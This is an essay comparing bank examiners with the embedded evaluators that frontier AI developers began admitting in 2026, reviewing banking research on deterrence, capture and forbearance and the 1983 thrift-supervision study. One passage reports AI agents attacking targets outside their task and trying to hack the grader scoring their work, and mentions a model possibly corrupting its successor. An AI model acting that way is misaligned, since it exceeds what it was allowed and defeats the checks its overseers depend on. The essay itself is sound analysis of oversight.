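# Does on-site supervision change risk-taking at frontier AI developers? The evidence from banking and from the first embedded evaluators

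## Bank examiners, embedded evaluators and what counts as risk-taking

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to admit teams of these evaluators in autumn 2026. The idea comes partly from banking, where government examiners have worked inside the largest banks for decades. Economists have studied bank examiners enough to offer some evidence on whether on-site supervision makes a firm take less risk. It is too early to tell for AI developers, where the arrangement is only weeks old.

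The comparison with banks came from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access, an arrangement he wrote "has precedent in the banking industry". The team would check whether the company kept to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the processes that train them. Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic had committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals or a law.

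A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it granted the access because it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, some of which is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

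Proposals for AI oversight had drawn on other industries too. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared what three heads of AI companies wanted. Amodei favoured an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a counterpart to FINRA, which US brokerage firms fund and which polices them under federal oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas bank supervisors monitor a firm year after year without approving most of what it does.

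### What a bank supervisor does

Governments examine banks because a bank's owners and managers do not bear the full cost when it fails. Deposit insurance covers part of the loss, other banks lose what the failed bank owed them, and its hurried asset sales push down the value of similar assets elsewhere. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York review of the research, set out the usual conclusion that banks, left alone, will take more risk than is good for society.

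Regulation and supervision, which people often confuse, both limit that risk. Regulation sets rules for all banks on who may own one, what business it may do and how much capital it must have. (Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.) Supervision is the continuing oversight of individual banks by examiners who use judgment. Examiners check that a bank follows the rules, but even at a bank that follows them all, they may find that managers don't understand the risks they are running, that controls don't work, or that the board wouldn't hear of trouble in time.

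Which agency supervises a bank depends on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. State agencies supervise state-chartered banks, together with the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it has not. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), though most of the very largest hold national charters. In 2021 the Federal Reserve reported some 3,700 supervisory staff, while the OCC had about 3,500 employees and the FDIC 5,800. Hirtle and Kovner caution that the figures are not comparable, since the FDIC's total includes people who manage the insurance fund and wind up failed banks.

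The basic unit of supervision is the on-site examination, in which examiners go to the bank and have access to its records, systems and staff. Federal law requires one at least every twelve months, or every eighteen for a well-rated bank with less than $3 billion in assets. Between visits, the agencies monitor banks off-site by reading the accounts and reports that banks file. During a visit, examiners read internal documents, question auditors, risk managers, executives and directors, and check whether individual transactions followed the bank's own policies. For instance, they pull a sample of loan files and judge for themselves whether the borrowers are likely to repay. Some reviews, such as the Federal Reserve's stress tests, cover many banks at once so that examiners can compare their practices.

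At the largest banks, examination is continuous. The agencies assign resident examiners full time to a single bank, often with a desk there, and the team works through one subject after another over the year. Amodei had this precedent in mind.

When examiners find a weakness, they usually start with a confidential demand that the bank fix it, called a Matter Requiring Attention or, if the problem is urgent, a Matter Requiring Immediate Attention. A bank that does not comply risks a lower rating and then a public enforcement action, which is a formal order or agreement that compels a change. Such actions can carry fines or limits on growth. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing past its size at the end of 2017, after staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The cap lasted until June 2025. Supervisors can also remove executives. As a last resort,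 an authority, usually the one that chartered the bank, can close it. The FDIC then pays insured depositors and sells what is left.

Embedded evaluators lack the powers of bank examiners. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, made this point in a CNBC article that 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) summarized in Chinese. Resident examiners can tell a large bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, change its managers or, in the extreme, close, while the evaluators in Amodei's proposal could only investigate and report. Hill thought that if a company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, they would be much like an internal compliance department. Hill also noted that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accuse them afterwards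 of having grown too close to the banks.

Evaluators have the advantage in publicity, because METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, subject to redaction, whereas bank examiners keep most of their findings secret. But examiners have the power to make a bank change its behaviour, which evaluators lack over AI developers. Evidence from one setting therefore applies only partly to the other.

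Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes recent federal policies that make it harder for bank examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap these policies. The research that Hirtle and Kovner reviewed predates them, so it describes examiners who worked under fewer limits than today's.

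### The CAMELS scale

Examiners summarize their view of a bank in a confidential CAMELS rating, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The agencies adopted the system in 1979 and added the final S in 1996. The letters stand for six components, which the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), a lobby group for large banks, describes roughly as follows.

| Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|
| Capital | Whether the bank could absorb potential losses, and how well its managers plan for them |
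| Asset quality | The soundness of its loans and securities, and its handling of the risks in them |
| Management | How well its leaders run the bank, control its risks and obey the law |
| Earnings | The strength of its income, from interest and other sources |
| Liquidity | Its cash position, and its policies for keeping enough cash within reach |
| Sensitivity to market risk | Its exposure to shifts in interest rates and to volatile markets |

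Examiners score each of the six components, then assign a composite based on their judgment of the whole bank rather than an average. The rating system has required them to give the management component "special consideration". A composite of 1 or 2 means the bank is sound, with modest weaknesses at most. A 3 means supervisors have real concerns, though failure is unlikely. A 4 indicates unsafe practices or conditions, and a 5 means failure is highly probable.

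When a bank's rating falls from 2 to 3, its deposit insurance costs more and regulators become reluctant to approve mergers and expansion. A small bank goes back to being examined every year instead of every eighteen months. The parent company can lose the "well managed" status that some lines of business require. The supervisor will normally want at least an informal written commitment from the board to fix the problems. A rating of 4 or 5 usually leads to a formal enforcement action and a place on the FDIC's list of problem banks.

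A rating is therefore a sanction as well as a measurement, and bankers resent it. BPI complains that examiners use the management score to mark down financially strong banks that disobey them, and it wants that component abolished or replaced. BPI is not neutral, since its members receive the ratings, but the agencies have moved partway towards its position. The interagency council responsible for the system has proposed to drop the special consideration given to the management component, and to allow a management rating of 3 or worse only where poor risk management creates material financial risk. The largest bank holding companies are rated on a separate scale, which covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

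### Risk-taking at a bank and at an AI developer

A bank takes risk when it makes choices that raise the chance of losses large enough to sink it, such as lending to weaker borrowers or operating with less capital. Researchers can follow this in numbers that banks already publish: loan losses, loans in arrears, capital as a share of assets, the volatility of profits or of the share price. One common measure combines several of them. Let *r* be a bank's average return on assets, *k* its capital as a share of assets, and *σ* the standard deviation of its returns. Then

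*z* = (*r* + *k*) / *σ*

counts how many standard deviations returns would have to fall below their average before losses used up the capital. A bank with an average return of 1%, capital of 9% and a standard deviation of 2% has a *z* of 5. If its returns become twice as volatile, *z* drops to 2.5. Researchers can also simply count failures, which are public and, in bad times, frequent. More than 500 US banks failed between 2008 and 2015.

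An AI developer takes risk through a different set of choices. It decides how capable a model to train next and how carefully to train it. It decides what work the model does inside the company, with which permissions and under what monitoring, and later whether to release it and with what safeguards. It also decides how quickly to move from one model to the next and how much of its staff and computing power to devote to safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) traces the size of the danger to choices like these. Criminals' ability to use a model to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

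Much of this happens before the public sees anything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, when the model might, for example, try to corrupt its successor. The post cites an incident from earlier in 2026 that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The incident did little damage. Apollo Research, which tests models for this sort of misbehaviour, says that examining the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

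The financial loss gives almost no guide to how much risk the developer had taken. Amodei reads the episode as a warning that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and this interpretation depends on a forecast about future models. Bank researchers seldom have to rely so heavily on near misses, because banks report ordinary loan losses every quarter in dollars.

The other candidate measures for AI also have problems. Safety spending is an input, and a developer might spend more because its models have become more dangerous. A late release may reflect caution or a shortage of chips. A developer also has no equivalent of bank capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause, and it could do great harm to outsiders while remaining solvent. Less risk is not automatically better in either industry. A bank can avoid loan losses by making no loans, and a developer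 that builds nothing forgoes the medical and economic benefits that Amodei expects from AI.

### Learning, behaviour and harm

People who say supervision works may mean that the supervisor learns more, that the firm behaves differently, or that less harm follows. Suppose a bank has lent too much to property developers. An examiner who spots the concentration in the loan files has learned more about the bank. If the bank then cuts back, its behaviour has changed. Harm falls only if fewer loans go bad in the next slump, and it may not fall if the bank has sold the loans to a weaker bank or put the money into something equally risky.

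On-site supervision most directly helps supervisors learn about a firm. Hirtle and Kovner describe a 1998 study by Berger and Davies, which found that examinations served as an audit of banks' loan valuations and produced new information about banks' condition, especially at weaker ones. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. This will weaken any pressure on the company that depends on an informed public.

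Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, leads a team that tests unreleased models for the major developers. According to 凤凰网科技, he thinks that evaluators can force a developer to consider the risks when it makes a decision, but they cannot veto that decision. Research on banks is more encouraging, although those banks knew that their examiners could escalate concerns. Hirtle and Kovner conclude that more intensive supervision lowers risk-taking with little effect on profits, but studies disagree about whether it also reduces lending.

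Harm is the hardest of the three to observe at an AI developer. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, the outcomes that worry people most have not happened, and a year without incidents could reflect either care or luck. Even a real change at one company might not make the world safer if a less careful rival overtook it. Amodei's plan accounts for this by following embedded evaluators with common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

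## Theory: how an examiner on site could change a firm's decisions, or fail to

### Why governments supervise banks

Deposit insurance and limited liability can together make a bad bet attractive to a bank's owners. Limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they put in. Suppose a bank has $10 million of its owners' money and $90 million of insured deposits, and invests it all in a venture that will return either $130 million or $60 million, with equal odds. The venture returns $95 million on average, a loss of $5 million. But the owners keep $40 million if it succeeds and owe nothing if it fails, so the bet is worth $20 million to them on average, twice their stake. If it fails, the insurer pays the missing $30 million. Depositors get their money back either way, so they have little reason to ask how the bank uses it. Hirtle and Kovner cite a 1977 model by Robert Merton that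 treats deposit insurance as an option. The riskier the bank, the more the option is worth to its owners, and supervisors' audits reduce its value.

Outsiders can't easily see such a bet, as Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026). A balance sheet shows how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not how carefully it checked the borrowers or what the buildings are worth now. Borrowers may keep up payments on badly made loans for years, until a slump. A bank can also move into a new line of lending much faster than a manufacturer can retool, because its raw material is money.

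Rules alone can't solve this, because nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, as an environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions. The rules instead set requirements for stand-ins such as capital, and banks adapt to them. When international rules required no capital against credit lines of up to a year, a high share of lines came to last just under a year. More recently, Tarullo has heard of banks offering lines that are formally "uncommitted" while informally assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks don't formally report these lines to regulators, so somebody has to be inside the bank to notice them.

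An AI developer's owners have limited liability too. They profit if a risky model succeeds, but if it does catastrophic harm they lose at most their stake, however much others lose. Peter Wills of GovAI, a research organisation, argues that ordinary liability law may deal poorly with risks on that scale. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills adds that government supervisors could learn about capabilities a developer has not announced and how it uses its own models.

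The parallel is loose, though. AI investors are uninsured, so they have more reason than insured depositors to watch the company, if only for threats to their money. Bank supervisors also have extensive rules that already reflect how much risk society will accept, and Tarullo thinks their main job is to stop banks from undermining those rules. Where no rule applies, supervisors must decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Evaluators at AI developers are closer to that position, and often have only the company's own commitments to measure it against.

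An examiner on site could change a firm's decisions by exposing it to punishment, by making it admit bad news, by improving its management or by informing outsiders.

### Detection and punishment

The economist Gary Becker proposed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) applies this to everything from robbery to tax evasion, and it extends easily to a firm considering a risk that its supervisor would object to. In a simple version, the firm takes the risk when

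*B* > *d* × *a* × *S*

where *B* is what the firm gains, *d* is the chance that the supervisor detects the risk, *a* is the chance that someone then acts, and *S* is the cost they impose on the firm.

| Situation | *B* | *d* | *a* | *S* | Expected cost | Does the firm take the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visits, heavy sanction | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Examiners on site, heavy sanction | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | No |
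| Examiners on site, light sanction | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | Yes |

When the sanction is heavy, putting examiners on site raises the expected penalty from 5 to 25, and the firm holds back, as it would at any *d* above 0.2. When the sanction is only 8, the firm goes ahead even though someone always acts on what the examiners find, because certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to 8, which is less than the gain. Putting examiners on site therefore cannot by itself deter a firm whose gain from the risk exceeds the largest sanction it could face.

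Embedded evaluators mainly raise *d*. Whether anyone acts on their findings depends on the developer's managers and board, and perhaps on a government. Much of the penalty would have to come from bad publicity.

The formula is crude because it assumes that the firm knows all these numbers and cares only about the average outcome. It also treats doubling the chance of detection as the same as doubling the sanction. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of punishment. If firms behave the same way, examiners on site will deter somewhat more than the formula implies, as long as there is a real sanction. But a bank close to failure may ignore even a heavy sanction. Its owners have almost nothing left to lose, so they may take bigger risks in the hope of recovering, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

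If supervision works by deterrence, banks should become more careful before an examiner has found anything. The same number of visits should achieve more when supervisors have stronger powers, and banks that are nearly insolvent should respond least.

### Forced recognition of bad news

When a bank expects to lose money on a loan, it must set aside a provision, which reduces its profit and so its capital, and managers would often rather wait. An examiner who has read the loan file can insist on the provision. If that pushes the bank's capital below a set level, supervisors must take certain measures, without having to prove that anybody misbehaved. Congress passed the law requiring this after many US mortgage lenders failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

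Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, uses a model in which a firm's insiders know its true earnings and outsiders must pay to check them. If checking is cheap, outsiders always check and insiders can't withhold anything. If it becomes expensive, outsiders lose both the money they spend on checks and whatever insiders withhold. Bisetti looked for this pattern after the Federal Reserve exempted about 1,300 smaller bank holding companies from detailed quarterly reporting in 2006, and so largely stopped monitoring them off-site. During the financial crisis, the exempted companies held down their provisions for bad loans more aggressively than slightly larger companies that still had to report. The result supports the mechanism, but it involves reports sent to the Federal Reserve and provides little evidence about the value of having examiners inside the bank.

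For an AI developer, bad news might be a test showing that a model is more dangerous than the company had hoped. An evaluator can press the company to include the result in its risk assessment. But including it does not lower any capital figure, so the finding may change nothing unless the company has already committed to a response.

If this mechanism is at work, a firm's reported losses should rise just after an examination, even though its loans are no worse than before. A researcher who used reported losses to measure new risk-taking could wrongly conclude that supervision had increased it.

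### Advice that improves management

If supervision lowers risk at little cost to profit, it is odd that banks don't take the same steps on their own. Hirtle and Kovner suggest some reasons. Better risk systems may cost a lot at the start and pay off slowly. Examiners see many banks and may carry good practice from one to another. They may also strengthen a bank's risk managers in arguments with colleagues who care more about this year's profit. This last effect seems the most likely to depend on the examiner being on site, where they can find out who lost the argument and why.

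Bisetti found signs that supervision benefits shareholders. The exempted companies' market-to-book ratios fell by 7% relative to those of slightly larger companies. Their spending on outside professionals rose by 25%, mostly for advice on internal controls. Bisetti interprets this as shareholders having to start paying for monitoring that the Federal Reserve used to provide. If supervision had only been a burden, share prices should have risen when it eased.

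Wills expects supervisors of AI developers to begin by spreading safety practices between companies. An embedded evaluator who worked at several developers could do the same, as far as confidentiality allowed. Such advice needs no threat to work. It should help badly run firms most, without reducing profits, and its effects should last after the examiner leaves, whereas deterrence should fade once the firm believes that nobody is watching.

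### Information for outsiders

Examiners could also influence a firm through its lenders, investors and customers, if those people knew what the examiners knew. The usual example is Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), fuller disclosure might have let outsiders raise alarms that regulators were not raising. Tarullo gives reason to doubt this. Bank analysts already knew about SVB's large holdings of long-dated bonds and the losses on them, but had no particular motive to take their concerns to the regulators. The large depositors, who had the most to lose, seemed mostly unconcerned until the bank announced that it needed more capital, and then they all rushed to withdraw their money at once. Published information therefore helps only if its readers have a reason to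 act on it, preferably before a crisis begins.

Publishing findings may also make it harder for examiners to collect information, as Prescott (2008) argues in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* A bank has less reason to be candid with an examiner whose notes will reach its creditors. The Richmond Fed distinguishes stress tests from routine examinations on these grounds. The government runs a stress test to reassure investors, so it has to publish the results, but that reason for publishing need not apply to a routine examination.

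Still, there is some evidence that publicity helps. Hirtle and Kovner report that Kohn and Liang interviewed current and former bankers and supervisors and concluded that stress testing had improved banks' risk management, largely because the Federal Reserve published its verdicts on the banks' internal processes. Nobody has observed the same programme without publication, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tests from that of the publicity.

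If publicity works, published findings should change behaviour more than equally good confidential ones. Companies should also respond more when their customers, investors or legislators can hurt them.

### Capture

Regulatory capture means that an overseer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it oversees. Examiners might go easy on a bank because they hope to work there. They might also spend so long among bankers that they begin to see problems as bankers do, even if they expect no reward.

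Tarullo accepts that both happen to some individuals but doubts that they explain much. A bank hiring an examiner would presumably want someone rigorous. Hirtle and Kovner report a study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi that followed supervisors' careers and found that moves between agencies and banks, in both directions, peak when enforcement is strongest. This looks more like banks hiring for expertise in the rules than banks rewarding leniency. But it doesn't rule out the slower change of outlook, because an examiner can become more lenient without changing jobs.

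Examiners may also face pressure from above. In good times, hardly anyone wants banks to lend less. When the agencies proposed guidance in January 2006 to restrain lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would harm growth. Many of the banks that failed a few years later had lost heavily on commercial property loans.

Wills thinks the danger is greatest when the industry pays and knows much more than the overseer, as AI developers do. If examiners are captured through familiarity, they should grow more lenient the longer they stay at one firm, and newcomers should find problems their predecessors let pass. If political pressure makes supervisors lenient, they should ease off everywhere in a boom, however often the agencies rotate their staff.

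### Forbearance

Supervisors sometimes know about trouble but delay acting on it, which is called forbearance. The economist Edward Kane developed the best-known explanation after the savings and loan crisis. He argued that officials put off closing a failed lender until they have left for a better-paid job, because closing it draws attention to the supervisor's own earlier failure, and that the losses grow in the meantime. Boot and Thakor built a formal model around a similar concern for reputation.

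Tarullo objects that these accounts confuse agency heads, who serve limited terms and can decide to delay a closure, with ordinary examiners, who may have no plans to leave and can't resist such a decision. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must review how the agency supervised the bank, and fear of that review ought to make examiners stricter. But when Tarullo asked supervisors about this over the years, they generally answered that a failure is unlikely and far off, while the career consequences of departing from their superiors' priorities are immediate. Examiners also fear that if their superiors overrule them, the bank will find out and stop listening to them.

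A regulator is sometimes right to delay action against a failing bank. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, show that one bank's failure can make depositors doubt the regulator's competence and withdraw their money from other banks it oversees. In that case, it can be best to give a failing bank time privately. In the model in *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (2005), waiting is better when a collapse in the value of loan collateral is unlikely, and prompt closure is better when it is likely.

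Forbearance lowers *a* in the deterrence formula. An examiner who detects every problem will still deter nothing if the firm expects no one to act. Under forbearance, the examiners' files should show the problem long before anyone acts on it, whereas a captured examiner may never have written it down. Delay should be longest where action would embarrass the supervisor or spread alarm. An evaluator who has publicly judged a developer's risks to be low could be similarly tempted to delay when contrary evidence turns up.

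### False reassurance

Even diligent examiners can do harm if their presence leads others to stop monitoring the firm. If owners spend more on controls when supervision eases, as Bisetti's result suggests, they probably spend less when it tightens, and the firm may end up no better monitored than before. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether examinations are timely and robust, so they can't easily judge whether their trust in examiners is justified. Complaints don't give them this information, because a bank will protest if examiners are too strict, but nobody outside will notice if they are too lax.

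Tarullo describes how conscientious management inside an agency can make this worse. Its leaders can't watch every examiner, so they set priorities, which accumulate into a checklist. Examiners who follow the checklist are safe from criticism, while an examiner who sets it aside to investigate an unusual new problem takes a personal risk. Banks then receive demands about minor matters on the list while a serious danger that isn't on it goes unexamined.

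This theory predicts that private parties will monitor a firm less once supervisors arrive, and that supervised firms will fail from risks their examiners were not checking for. It also predicts that investors will respond to the presence of examiners, regardless of how good the examiners' work is.

### Guarded staff and displaced risk

People who know that an examiner can read everything may write less down. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, analyse a bank that can build several models of its own risk and choose which to show its regulator. The regulator can discover the hidden models by monitoring the bank, but the bank responds by producing less information. In their analysis, close monitoring is still worthwhile when the bank's private gain from the extra information is very high or very low, so the case against it is strongest when that gain is moderate.

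The equivalent at an AI developer would be a researcher who raises a concern in person instead of in writing, or a team that decides not to run a test because the result might look bad. If evaluators had this effect, the company would probably write fewer internal documents and run fewer voluntary tests after they arrived. The evaluators would also find fewer problems, but the same would happen if the company had become safer, so that decline alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

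Firms may also move a risk to where examiners aren't looking. Hirtle and Kovner cite studies in which guidance on commercial property loans and on loans to heavily indebted companies reduced that lending at the banks it targeted, though those banks could take other risks and other lenders could take over the business. But Ivanov, Ranish and Wang found that small banks tended to restructure shared loans to stay within a federal review programme, presumably because they valued the scrutiny.

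A developer could shift risky work to a contractor or to a stage of training that its evaluators don't cover. If this is common, risk should fall in the work that evaluators cover and rise in the work just outside it, and studies that compare individual firms will overstate how much safer supervision makes the whole industry.

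## Studies of banks that received more or less supervision

Supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison makes supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compares the hours that Federal Reserve examiners logged at banks with the banks' results. Banks that received more hours had more bad loans, more volatile profits and slower growth. To measure the effect of supervision, economists therefore look for natural experiments, which are events that change supervision for some banks and not others for reasons unrelated to their risk.

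The amount of supervision a bank already had also matters, because taking away its only supervisor may have a very different effect from giving a well-supervised bank a few more hours. An AI developer that admits embedded evaluators for the first time is more like a bank that gets its first examiner, and only one of the main studies comes close to that case.

### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

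Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers. In 1980 they held about half of all US mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The one for the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, was based in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texans had lobbied since the 1950s to move it to Dallas, but Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked the move. Arkansas lost influence after Senator John McClellan died in 1977. In 1983 the national board that ran the system approved the move, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach.

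The bank moved that September, a few months after the decision, and offered its staff little help with relocating. In its supervision division, 37 of the 48 employees resigned, including the chief. Almost all the rest were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field agents remained, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, who divided the district along the Red River. They had almost 500 thrifts to supervise across 550,000 square miles, whereas later in the decade a supervisor normally had no more than three.

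*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) used the move to study what thrifts do when supervision nearly stops. The decision to move and the resignations were unrelated to the condition of the district's thrifts. Nobody had decided that the supervisors were dispensable, and before the move the regional bank's president had written to the national board that it was especially important to keep them.

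Some oversight continued because the thrift system also had examiners, who worked for the national board and left in smaller numbers. But their powers were narrow. Kandrac and Schlusche explain that the industry had lobbied after the Great Depression to limit examiners' discretion. Examiners checked a thrift's books against the rules, but they could not judge what its loans were worth or tell it to set money aside for losses. The supervisors made those judgments and raised them with the thrift's directors. The number of examinations per thrift also fell by 28% in the year after the move, and most now took part of a day instead of several days. In 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share.

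Supervision stayed weak until the start of 1986, when the chairman of the national board persuaded ten of the other eleven districts to lend the ninth district a total of 250 staff for six weeks. San Francisco lent none because Californian thrifts were in trouble too. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 number, and many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76% from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

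To measure the effect of losing the supervisors, Kandrac and Schlusche compared ninth-district thrifts with thrifts in the other districts, before and after the move. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the average share of assets that ninth-district thrifts held in risky property investments before and after it, and let *C*₀ and *C*₁ be the same averages elsewhere. The estimated effect is

(*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

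Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected thrifts nationwide, such as a change in interest rates. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the move, which is plausible because their risky shares had moved in parallel during the year before. Kandrac and Schlusche included only federally chartered thrifts because the same rules applied to them everywhere, so any difference would come from supervision rather than regulation. The ninth district had about 170 of these thrifts.

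The study measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property loans, loans to buy and develop land, and property ventures that thrifts ran through subsidiaries. Congress had opened much of this business to thrifts in 1980 and 1982, and few of their managers knew it well. People considered it risky before the move. Under a rule that lapsed in 1980, thrifts had to hold capital equal to 3% of a single-family mortgage but 7% or 8% of a commercial or development loan.

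After the supervisors left, the ninth-district thrifts moved quickly into this lending. Their risky share had been just under 10% before the move. Up to the middle of 1985, it rose by an average of about 5 percentage points more than the share elsewhere, or about 3.5 after adjustments for local economic conditions and differences between thrifts. By the end of that year the gap had passed 7 points. The ninth-district thrifts also grew 15 to 21% more than thrifts elsewhere.

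Their reported capital rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets, which made them look safer. But the increase came from counting more items such as goodwill and deferred losses on assets they had sold, which thrift accounting then allowed. Without these items, their capital fell by about 1 percentage point relative to thrifts elsewhere. That was a large drop, since the average US thrift reported capital of only about 3.5% by the mid-1980s.

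Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the extra risk caused about 24 more failures and that these cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars. To get these figures, they estimated how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in the other districts and applied the result to the ninth, a calculation they describe as naive. It implies that the extra risk raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points, compared with a 26% probability of failure in the other districts.

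Failures in the ninth district also cost more, by 30 to 48% of the failed thrift's assets. One reason is that the authorities closed thrifts there later. A year before failing, a ninth-district thrift had two to three times the odds of already being below the required minimum capital. This may have happened mostly because too few people were there to notice, though it looks like forbearance. The other reason is that buyers took over less of what the failed thrifts owned and left more bad assets with the insurance fund. These comparisons cover failures up to 1990, long after examiners had returned, so the two-year shortage of examiners probably does not explain the whole difference. Kandrac and Schlusche kept the findings on both risk and cost in the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2021.

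Oil could have produced a similar pattern, because Texas and Louisiana depended on it and a boom might have drawn thrifts into property lending however many supervisors they had. Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas, where oil contributed less than 2% of output on average, with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. After adjustments, the risky share still rose by about 5 percentage points more in Arkansas. The main result also held when they left out Texas, when they compared the district with other oil states, and when they paired each thrift with its closest match elsewhere. Commercial banks in the ninth district, which shared its economy but had different supervisors, showed no clear increase in risky lending.

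These checks make the study unusually convincing, but it covers only one event in one district. Anything else that affected only that district's thrifts in late 1983 would look the same in the figures as the change in supervision. For example, the regional bank also lent to its thrifts, and the move could have disrupted that lending, although a disruption should have slowed the thrifts' growth.

The increase in risk stopped when the 250 visiting examiners arrived. The halt is weaker evidence of supervision's effect than the increase, because the price of oil collapsed in early 1986 and would have discouraged property lending in Texas regardless of who examined the thrifts. If the visiting examiners did cause the halt, they did so without knowing the thrifts beforehand, which counts against the idea that supervision works mainly through advice from people who know a firm well.

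Deterrence fits better, because the thrifts started taking more risk soon after the supervisors left, and the visiting supervisors brought a wave of enforcement. But deterrence should work least on firms close to insolvency, and Kandrac and Schlusche found no difference between thrifts with more and less capital. Their estimate is imprecise, though, and most thrifts had so little capital that even the stronger ones may have felt they had little to lose. The accounting tricks suggest that supervisors had also been making thrifts admit bad news. A lack of advice may have contributed too, since the thrifts were entering a business new to them.

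The episode is the closest that banking research comes to measuring the effect of a first examiner, though it mostly measures the effect of losing one. It is encouraging for overseers with modest powers, because many people considered this agency "the most ineffectual supervisor in the United States", as Kandrac and Schlusche note in a later version of the study quoted in Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020). Yet even its supervisors could ask a thrift's board for changes, and the national board that backed them could order a thrift to stop a practice or remove its managers. Embedded evaluators at AI developers aren't backed by any body with similar powers. The thrifts also had insured deposits, little capital and new freedom to take risks, so they may have reacted more strongly than a healthier firm would.

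### Extra hours for the largest banks in a district

Few banks lose their supervisors so abruptly, and most research deals with smaller differences in supervisory attention. Hirtle and colleagues found such a difference in how the Federal Reserve divides supervision among its twelve regional Reserve Banks. Each supervises the bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) with headquarters in its district. The district boundaries reflect the importance of banking centres in 1913 and have not changed, although the industry has moved. At the end of 2014, the largest holding company in the St. Louis district had assets of $26 billion, while the fifth largest in the New York district had $516 billion. A company with $25 billion would have ranked second in St. Louis but far below the top five in New York.

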